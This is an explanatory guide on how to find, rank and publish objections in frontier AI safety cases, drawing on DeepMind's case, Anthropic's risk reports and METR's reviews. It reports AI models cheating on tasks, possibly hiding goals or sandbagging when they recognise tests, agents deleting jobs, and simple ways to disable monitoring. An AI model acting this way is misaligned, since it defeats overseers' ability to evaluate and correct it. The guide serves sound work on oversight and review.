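Here is the calculation with invented numbers for the power-company model, which has just failed the practice tasks:

| Claim | Chance of this result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio |
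|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the model cannot do the tasks without help | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| Broad: the model cannot carry out the attack even with good scaffolding | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |

A reader who starts with 10% doubt about each claim should lower it to about 0.5% for the narrow claim, but only to about 6% for the broad one. A model that could carry out the attack with scaffolding would often still fail without it, so that failure is only weak evidence for the broad claim.

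The reviewers gave ratings in words instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for DeepMind's narrow claims that, on these tests, the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the measured kinds of situational awareness. They found only weak support for the broad claims that it lacked those abilities in real use.

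Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests were variations on one task. A model could fail them because it was bad at using tools, even if it understood its situation well. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim, and two others counted slightly against it.

The two people who did this work found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. They recommend it only if there is time. A small team would probably learn more by checking sources and looking for counterexamples.

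### Building counter-cases

A list of defeaters can make a safety case look weak in many small ways without showing whether the case fails. A counter-case shows how several defeaters combine against a claim the conclusion depends on. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases arguing that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The reviewers directed one counter-case at the tests. DeepMind had accepted that a model might do badly on purpose but hadn't ruled this out, so the results showed only the least the model could do. The reviewers also argued that no amount of testing from the outside can establish the failure rates of about one in a billion expected of systems that could do severe harm. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing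 a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. This argument is correct, but it applies to every safety case that relies only on tests, so it is little help in judging whether DeepMind's tests were good.

The case against relying on human oversight is stronger because it challenges the premise that made top human-level stealth seem necessary. DeepMind had not described who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, tire of alerts and have less time per item as the volume of work grows. The assessment's reviewers could cite DeepMind's own data, which showed that models in one test swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection. Authors sometimes publish the best evidence against one claim in support of another, so a critic should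 check all the results against every claim.

The last counter-case was that tests of a finished model cannot by themselves justify its release. DeepMind also needed to show that it controlled later changes to the model, that the model could not tamper with the testing software, that someone had authority to stop a release, and that staff were competent and free to report problems. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general.

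The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, as Leveson recommends. This counters the authors' bias but introduces the opposite bias. Some of the reviewers' objections concern whether the case follows the rules of a notation used with Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create. A reader who wants to know how dangerous the model is can rank those objections low.

### Ranking what the search finds

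A simple way to rank objections is to multiply the chance that each is right by how far it would move the conclusion if it were. If the scaffolding objection has a 50% chance of being right and would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 2% to 10%, it scores four percentage points. If it is 90% certain that two practice tasks had confusing instructions, but correcting for this would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.5%, that objection scores less than half a point. The developer should spend its time on scaffolding, even though it is much surer of the other problem.

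Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest considering a defeater's effect on confidence in the main claim, its effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that it will stand up to investigation, and the effort needed to resolve it. Effort helps a developer decide what to tackle first, but it shouldn't affect what readers see first, because the objections that are hardest to resolve would then come last.

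They also show that being confident in a long argument requires even higher confidence in each part. They took a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which every part had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If one objection lowers confidence in a single part to 90%, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%. These figures assume that the parts are independent. If several parts rest on the same tests, one objection can weaken all of them, so it should rank higher.

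The RobotCorp study rates the severity of its defeaters but doesn't rank them. A table gives 18, grouped by the part of the argument each one targets, with its status and its severity. Seventeen were still unresolved, and the other no longer applied because the team had dropped the premise it attacked. The team rated six as high severity, including these:

- the AI might act faster than its overseers could respond;
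- one fault might disable several safeguards at once;
- scaffolding and memory might give the AI abilities that it lacked in tests;
- employees might change how they work in ways that nobody could foresee.

How serious an objection was depended on which argument the company relied on. RobotCorp had borrowed DeepMind's argument that a model lacked dangerous abilities. The possibility that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them seriously threatened that argument, but was irrelevant to the argument that other safeguards would contain the model. The team therefore planned to drop the borrowed argument in a future version.

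The objections also changed the decision. RobotCorp's chief executive had wanted the AI for general use, but the team restricted it to product software, added safeguards and in the end asked only whether to pay for more work on controls and evidence. So much remained unresolved partly because RobotCorp is fictional and nobody gathered evidence for its new safeguards. Still, an objection that nobody can answer on paper may be a reason to narrow a release or delay it.

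### Using AI to look for objections

Developers can also ask a language model to look for defeaters, which takes minutes instead of months. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 on two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already found 103 defeaters in the collider case and 20 in the drone case. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no background on either system.

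In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible new problems for the drone, such as having to dodge attacking birds, which does happen. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched.

The model's misses are more worrying than its hit rate suggests. It struggled with defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption, such as whether the collider's engineers were monitoring the right signal. In the DeepMind case, the reviewers' most important additions were of this kind. Hit rates also measure only how much of the human list the model reproduced, so they don't account for objections that the humans also missed.

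GPT-3.5 is far behind today's models, so its results are a poor guide to what they can do. *CoDefeater* also doesn't report how many of the model's suggestions were worthless, which matters because someone has to read them all. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes approaches like this as promising, but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

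Human judgement is also unreliable. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed two safety experts' ratings of about 170 AI-generated defeaters from the collider case and a case for a car's cruise control. The experts had rated how well each defeater described the flaw, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

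The lowest figure understates how well the experts agreed. They agreed on 42 of the 75 reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, but both gave most reasons the top score, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The experts were also rating how specific and reasonable each defeater was, and a defeater can be both without affecting the conclusion much.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the rating. Its average score was 0.84 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. But it learned from defeaters that the experts had agreed on, so it may do worse on disputed ones, where a developer would most want help.

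A model can find more objections if it has access to internal records, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report. But if the document is about whether that same model has hidden goals, the model's failure to object is weak evidence that the document is sound. The RobotCorp study treats an AI agent interfering with the safety case as a separate risk. A model from another company would be a more independent critic, although few developers would want to give it their internal records.

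### How a search goes wrong

Authors who search their own work for objections may pick ones they can easily answer. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) warns about frivolous challenges and about "defeater gaming", in which a list of objections, or defeaters, projects false confidence. It proposes a card that records 16 things about each defeater, including who found it, how, and with what expertise, how severe it is, and why it was prioritised or dismissed. Readers can then see whether every objection came from the team that wrote the safety case. The researchers based the card on 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

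The RobotCorp study offers several questions that can help authors notice what they have left out. Have they excluded awkward facts? Do they admit doubts in one section and ignore them in the conclusion? Does the argument work only because they defined the system narrowly? Have they played down experts who disagree? The study also suggests that a decision-maker who feels uneasy about a case should investigate why, and record the worry as a defeater if the investigation doesn't resolve it.

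When the team applied the prompts about suppressed doubts to its own safety case, it found nothing. There may have been nothing to find, but one would also expect this result from authors reviewing their own work. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to find flaws. A developer could also ask its best-known critics for the one objection they would most like to see answered. This takes only an email and makes a weak selection of objections much harder to defend.

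Outside reviewers who see the author's objections too early can't know what they would have found on their own. Half of the defeaters in the DeepMind review were already on the company's list, and the counter-case about oversight built on several of them. That may simply mean that DeepMind had found good ones, but the reviewers can't be sure. Independent notes, written before reviewers see the list, are therefore useful even when they repeat many of the same points.

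A search can also produce too many objections. There are always more to find, and a board that receives 50 in no particular order may read only the first few. A team can reasonably stop when most new objections are variations on old ones, or would barely change the conclusion even if they were right. It can stop much sooner if the claim is too vague to assess. The DeepMind reviewers noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing information and saved much of their four months' work.

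## How to write an objection and its answer

A search leaves the developer with a ranked list of objections. Each one near the top needs a written entry, including the estimate of remaining risk that DeepMind left out. A useful entry has six parts:

1. the objection, in words that the people who hold it would accept;
2. the claim, inference or piece of evidence it attacks;
3. the evidence for it;
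4. the developer's answer;
5. what the answer leaves open, and how much risk that adds;
6. what finding would change the document's conclusion.

The simplest way to get the first part right is to show the draft to someone who holds the objection. Developers may be tempted to leave the last part vague, because it commits them to something. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether a model could hide flaws in code for later models to exploit. It believed it could prevent this and, if required, would spend what was necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz asked when that spending would be required and what it would take, and he wanted a commitment to act at that point.

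### How far one objection moves an estimate

Suppose the power-company developer has now tested its model with the best scaffolding its staff could build, and the model still failed the practice tasks. The developer puts the risk of a successful attack in the next six months at 1%. A critic objects that outsiders will build better scaffolding than the staff did. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that she is right, and that the risk would then be 8%. The new estimate is the weighted average:

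0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%

The developer still thinks the critic is probably wrong, but the estimate has risen by 70%, and nearly half of the 1.7% comes from the possibility that she is right.

This calculation works only if 1% is the risk when the objection is wrong. If the developer already allowed for better scaffolding in the 1%, the calculation counts that risk twice. The entry should make clear what the original figure included. Otherwise, readers who see the estimate stay at 1% after a serious objection cannot tell whether the developer had already counted it or ignored it.

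Both inputs are judgements, so other values are worth trying. If the objection has a 5% chance of being right, the estimate is 1.35%, and if it has a 20% chance, the estimate is 2.4%. Suppose the developer has promised not to release a model with a risk above 2%. The estimate reaches that limit when the objection has about a 14% chance of being right, so the developer should watch for any finding that would raise the chance that far.

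### The same entry, written badly and well

Here is a bad entry for the scaffolding objection:

> Some critics claim that future tools could turn our model into an unstoppable hacker. We take all such concerns seriously, but this scenario is speculative. We will continue to monitor developments in this area.

The critic never mentioned an unstoppable hacker, and readers can't tell which step of the argument she disputes or what evidence she has. Calling her objection "speculative" doesn't answer it, because the developer's own claim about the next six months is also a prediction. Promising to "monitor developments" doesn't commit the developer to running any more tests.

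A better version might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | Our staff built the scaffolding for our tests in four weeks. Many more people will work on scaffolding after release, and theirs could let the model complete an attack that it failed in our tests. |
| What it attacks | The step from "the model failed the practice tasks" to "the model cannot carry out the attack in the next six months". |
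| Evidence for it | Within six months of our last release, outsiders' scaffolding raised that model's pass rate on similar tasks from 20% to 35%. |
| Answer | The new model failed all 40 practice tasks with our scaffolding and got more than halfway through only two. The real attack is harder than any of them, so an improvement like the last one would probably not be enough. |
| What remains | We see a 10% chance that outside scaffolding will be good enough to matter, and we put the risk at 8% if it is. This raises our estimate from 1% to 1.7%, below our limit of 2%. Our head of security has accepted the remaining risk. |
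| What would change our conclusion | Every month, we will test the model with the best public scaffolding. If it passes three of the 40 tasks, we will suspend access and redo the estimate. |

The critic may still think that 10% is too low, and can point out that one earlier release is weak evidence. But she can now work out that if the chance is 20%, the risk is above the developer's own limit. The cut-off of three tasks is somewhat arbitrary, but the developer chose it before knowing the results, so it can't easily change the cut-off later.

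### Four honest outcomes

A developer can refute an objection, reduce the risk with a safeguard, accept what is left as a residual doubt, or change the conclusion. Here is how each might look for the scaffolding objection, again with invented numbers:

| Outcome | What happens | Chance that the objection is right | Risk if it is right | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Outside specialists build much better scaffolding, and the model still fails every task | 1% | 8% | 1.1% |
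| Reduced by a safeguard | The developer cuts off users whose activity resembles an attack | 10% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Accepted as residual doubt | The developer learns nothing new, and states and accepts the risk | 10% | 8% | 1.7% |
| Conclusion changed | With the specialists' scaffolding, the model passes several tasks | 60% | 8% | 5.2% |

Even a refuted objection keeps a small chance of being right, because the specialists may have missed something too.

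A safeguard lowers the risk without making the objection wrong, so the objection should stay in the document for as long as the release depends on the safeguard, which could fail. Mowshowitz describes one such precaution at Anthropic. The company reviews a model before using it internally, but the evidence at that stage comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. It therefore began with limited use of its unreleased Model 2, in places where it had better controls.

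When a developer accepts a residual doubt, its decision stays the same but its estimate should still go up. It would be dishonest to call the objection accepted and leave the estimate at 1%.

A changed conclusion can mean a narrower release, a delay or a higher risk rating, as when Anthropic later corrected its February rating upward.

### Marking a challenge in a diagram

Many safety engineers draw their arguments as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation, with claims ("goals") in rectangles, evidence ("solutions") in circles, and arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. Version 3 of the standard, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club published in 2021, added a way to draw objections. The author puts the objection in its own box, with its evidence underneath, and draws a dashed arrow from it to what it challenges, which can be a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between the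 two. If the challenge succeeds, the author crosses out the target to mark it as defeated.

In a diagram of the power-company argument, an arrow would run from the scaffolding objection to the link between the failed tasks and the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. The developer could draw its answer as a challenge to the objection.

A reviewer can quickly see from such a diagram which objections have no answer. But a cross is all or nothing, so it is a poor way to record that an objection has a 10% chance of being right. The diagram works best as an index to the written entries.

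### Where the entry goes

An objection to a single claim belongs beside that claim, where readers are deciding whether to believe it. A separate section on how the assessment could be wrong suits objections that affect several claims at once, such as the worry that the developer has overlooked a whole type of danger. An appendix suits minor objections and the full list, but not an objection to a claim that the conclusion depends on.

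In August, Anthropic put the main limitations of its misalignment argument in a separate section. Claim 1, on page 27, is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. The warning that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes comes 40 pages later. People who read straight through will see the warning before the overall risk rating on page 71, as they should, but those who look up only Claim 1 need a cross-reference to find it.

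Most people will read only a summary, often written by someone else. The Next Web pointed out that most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, although it considered the missing biological-weapons filters, covered in the report's fourth section, more serious. That rating was easy to report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in one sentence that Anthropic had raised it from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

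A summary should therefore give the estimate after the objections, followed by the objection that matters most:

> We put the risk of a successful attack in the next six months at 1.7%. Nearly half of that risk comes from the possibility that outsiders will build much better scaffolding than ours. We will test for this every month.

A journalist who quotes only the summary's first sentence still passes on a figure that accounts for the objection. If the summary gave 1% first and mentioned scaffolding afterwards, quoting only the first sentence would leave the objection out.

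A table can also do this. Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview began with an overview table that covered the threat model, the AI model, and its current use, capabilities and tendencies. A table like that could easily include a row for the strongest objection.

### Anthropic's argument and its own doubts

In its August report, Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means acting against what the company intends. It distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and pervasive misalignment, which would appear in many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which might appear only in situations the tests miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

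Mowshowitz agrees that this formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He went through the claims one by one:

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable, if it means only catastrophic harm |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, but doubts some of the arguments |
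| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but the arguments seem weak |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical of several steps |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Disagrees: if nobody had detected the problem, probably nobody would have dealt with it |
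| 7. Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | His guess too, but not obvious |

He accepted five of the eight, at least tentatively. But he had expected stronger arguments, and he finished the report modestly less confident that the risk was low.

Anthropic lists four main ways its argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. Context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

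Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points and then "doesn't alter its conclusions". This is too strong for the overall rating. Anthropic thought its claims made the risk very low, but it had become less certain about its argument, so it rated the risk low instead.

A concession does not always have to change a claim. The word "unlikely" in Claim 1 already allows for a chance that models have strong covert capabilities, and the power-company developer's 1% might already have allowed for better scaffolding.

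Mowshowitz's complaint is stronger about how the claims depend on each other. He notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then fail to prevent a catastrophe. The risk is 2% × 10% = 0.2%.

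Now suppose the model can evade oversight. Tests that found nothing wrong are then much less reassuring, and the safeguards are less likely to catch the model, so the two chances might be 20% and 90%. That gives a risk of 18%. Even if there is only a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall estimate is:

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 18% ≈ 1.1%

This is more than five times the original 0.2%. If an author concedes that Claim 1 might be false but doesn't revise the claims that depend on it, readers will greatly underestimate the effect of the concession.

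In Claim 8, Anthropic rates one part of the total risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low. Mowshowitz points out that the total must then be at least low, since it can't be lower than any of its parts, so he rejects Anthropic's statement that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. The wording of Claim 8 supports him, unless Anthropic was using "low" more loosely there. He isn't aware of any strict definitions of these ratings and would lean towards "medium". According to a heading in his later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

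Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the cybersecurity incidents, which are also not among its four listed limitations, so readers can't easily tell whether those limitations affected the rating. If Anthropic had written an entry for each limitation and stated its effect on the estimate, Mowshowitz could have checked whether the company had taken his objections into account.

Claim 3 rests partly on the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic looks for signs of misalignment. Anthropic later admitted, after investigating the cybersecurity incidents, that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

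An entry should state in advance that findings like this would be reasons to revise a claim. This finding weakens the evidence for Claim 3 but doesn't refute the claim, because a model can behave badly in one incident without being misaligned across many situations. Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning Claude Mythos 5 showed in its incident had decreased over time across Anthropic's production models. Anthropic has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

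### Straw men, weak answers and minor caveats

An author can produce a straw man without misquoting anyone, by answering only the clearest version of an objection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic follows this pattern in the August report by arguing that the clearest form of a danger is unlikely and then concluding that the danger as a whole is unlikely. The power-company developer would make the same mistake if it showed that the model could not get past the main login page and concluded that the model could not get in at all, when it might still get in through a maintenance contractor's laptop.

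An author can also create a straw man by conceding a point close to the one the critic made. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz worries that tests are least informative about a dangerously misaligned model, because such a model has a reason to behave well when it recognises one. This could be a serious problem even if most models rarely recognise tests, so an author who discussed only how often they do would not have answered him.

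Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's reliance on a list of eight routes to harm. Because the company knew the list when it worked out its answers, success against those eight routes doesn't show how well it would handle a ninth. A developer could test this by finishing its safeguards, then asking outsiders for new routes to harm and reporting how many the safeguards would already stop.

Some answers sound more reassuring than they are. A METR staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring of its models and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, but while he was editing his post, a Claude model pointed out that it meant worse weaknesses existed. A developer who gives this answer should also explain what it has done about the worse weaknesses.

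Other answers are useful but incomplete. Anthropic disclosed that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict which of its activities go unmonitored, and that there are some simple ways to disable the monitoring. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these. This is some evidence that the models don't know about them, but it again depends on Claim 1, since a model could deliberately leave them out.

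Sometimes an author mentions an objection without really answering it. In one incident Mowshowitz describes, unmonitored AI agents working on sensitive Anthropic systems deleted several other jobs. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of those systems, and said it was working on closing the gap. That was candid, but readers also need to know how much risk the gap adds and when the company expects to close it.

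If a developer has no answer to an objection, it should say so and raise its risk estimate. It should not invent an answer, even though unanswered objections made texts slightly less persuasive in experiments.

Too many minor caveats can hide an important objection. A developer could set a cut-off, for example by putting an objection in the main text only if it adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the risk estimate, and listing the rest in an appendix. The main text should still give the combined effect of the smaller objections, because twenty that each add 0.05 points would double an estimate of 1%.

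### Objections too dangerous to print

Describing some objections in full would help an attacker. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text whose public benefit did not justify publishing it. Its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees and METR could read everything it had redacted. Anthropic asked the Stress-Testing Team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

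A developer can usually withhold the method of attack and still publish most of the entry. The power-company developer might write:

> We know of a way to disguise requests about control systems so that our filters miss them. We have described it only to two outside reviewers, because the details would help attackers. Accounting for this method raises our estimate from 1.7% to 1.9%. Both reviewers agree with the redaction, but one thinks the estimate should be 2.5%.

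Readers can see that the reviewer's estimate is above the developer's limit of 2%, so the disagreement matters for the release. They learn nothing here that would help them get past the filters.

Critics can have the same difficulty. Mowshowitz worries that part of Anthropic's argument about engineered misalignment is wrong, but he prefers not to go into detail in public. Developers should give such critics a private way to submit objections. They can then publish how many objections they received, which claims these concerned and how far they changed the estimate.

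## How to publish reviewers' disagreements

In the last example, one reviewer put the risk at 2.5%, above the developer's limit of 2%. Readers know this only because the developer published it. A developer that asks for reviews has to decide beforehand what it will do when a reviewer disagrees. Much of the public experience with such disagreements comes from Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed since 2025.

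### Why a reviewer's objection may count for more

Authors choose which weaknesses in their assessment to list, and may miss or avoid the worst one. A reviewer chooses her objections independently, so readers learn something from which ones she raises and which she doesn't. She may also know things the authors don't. For example, METR runs its own tests on Anthropic's models and can compare the results with the company's claims.

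These advantages depend on five arrangements:

1. Who selects the reviewer. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of writing a favourable review. A developer that quietly asks three of them will get at least one favourable review 87.5% of the time, and can publish only that one. Naming the reviewer before she starts prevents this.
2. What access she gets. From the draft alone she can find flaws in the reasoning, but she will struggle to notice evidence that the authors left out.
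3. Whether she sees the redacted text. If she doesn't, she can't tell readers whether it matters.
4. Whether the authors may revise first. Revision improves the document, but it can also remove all trace of the weakness she found.
5. Who controls publication. A developer with a veto has most reason to use it on the most damaging reviews.

### The 2025 pilot report

Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. Both teams accepted that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but doubted some of the arguments for it. Bowman and colleagues rejected some of the criticisms and thought more discussion could have settled others. They published without waiting for agreement, so readers could see the disagreements.

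METR received the draft on 20 August. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) lists what else METR saw, including the stress-testing team's draft review, sample data from alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked whether the company could confirm each one. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests.

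Another concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model may behave just as badly without writing the reasons down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

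Nothing suggests that Anthropic's first answer was dishonest. The company seems not to have checked carefully until an outsider asked. But a company can only report what it knows on a checklist, and Anthropic kept finding problems of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its August 2026 disclosure that the chain of thought had accidentally influenced rewards in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted there that it had found more of these leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

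METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These totals understate how much changed, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points METR raised in conversation.

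One significant issue was that the model might reason about bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down. Another was that it might recognise alignment tests more easily than Anthropic thought. METR also couldn't tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of two kinds of sabotage.

METR also raised a minor objection about scaffolding. Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought that very expensive scaffolding, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might let the model reliably do software tasks that take a person an hour. It thought this barely changed the risk, because such scaffolding would be impractical and hour-long tasks are far easier than serious sabotage.

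Readers know that several objections disappeared, but because METR did not publish the earlier list of issues, they can't tell whether Anthropic answered them with new evidence or simply reworded its claims.

### Two versions of the same review

METR changed this practice for Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the version of 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. METR published both reviews in March, with a list of the issues it had removed. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

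In both versions, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also made two major objections in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

METR first objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. The model might recognise artificial tests as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The model had also misbehaved in ways that the alignment assessment missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Still, an assessment that missed some mild misbehaviour may also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

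The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and made few testable predictions about long tasks.

METR gave separate verdicts on whether it agreed with each claim and whether Anthropic's reasoning supported it. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows which verdicts moved after the revision:

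| Anthropic's claim | Problems with the reasoning | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained in the usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals | Significant at first, none or only minor after revision | Mostly agree at first, agree after revision |
| 2. The assessment found no sign of such goals | None or only minor | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant | Uncertain |
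| 4. The model's limits and Anthropic's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant | Agree |

When the first section introduced Anthropic's argument, Claim 3 seemed essential to it. METR was uncertain about Claim 3 both times but could still accept the conclusion, partly because it agreed with Claim 4. If a model can't do much harm, it matters less whether it can hide its goals.

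METR also had evidence that wasn't in the report. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new feats, and METR said it would have been less confident without this evidence. This is fairly good evidence about the model's abilities, because many people had tried to get the most out of it. It is much weaker evidence against hidden goals, since a model hiding them would also behave well for a few weeks. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model in February, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the company had good enough reasons at the time.

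The revision left both of METR's major objections in place but removed 2 of its 8 significant issues and 6 of its 15 minor ones. For instance, METR withdrew its complaint that Anthropic's argument for Claim 1 covered mainly one kind of training, although bad goals might come from other kinds.

Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved other issues. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, and it labelled each issue that a private answer had resolved. Readers can't check those answers, but they know which of METR's judgements depend on them.

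Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models in a test of whether a model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

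### Agreeing with a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had judged that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. METR agreed but thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

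METR agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, mainly its own tests and the absence of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have called some of its own objections critical.

Most of the criticism concerned the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also objects to the wording of a heading, which introduced the question as being about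 capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might feel pressure to lower their answers when talking with a colleague. It saw only summaries of these conversations, and found no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong.

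But Anthropic had counted one employee as a "no" who never directly answered the question. The correct count was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. It then wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report, and said in the summary that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. A footnote explains the assumption, but people who skip footnotes wouldn't know there had been a mistake. METR again tells people to use the original review.

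METR finished the updated review before Anthropic had changed the public report, and promised another update if the changes were materially different. Waiting for the correction before removing the issue would be safer, because otherwise the developer gets credit for a correction it has only promised.

METR's most interesting objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction, and that this could be dangerous too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was reporting by August that Claude had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This suggests that METR was right to worry about that gap in the argument, though it doesn't show that the February rating was wrong.

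The February report covered four kinds of danger. METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research but explicitly excluded the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The missing biological-weapons filters fell under one of those excluded sections. METR might also have missed the gap if it had reviewed that section, but a checklist can test an assumption like "the filters run on all traffic." Anyone who heard only that METR had agreed with Anthropic's ratings might have thought somebody outside had checked the whole report.

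### What a redaction check covers

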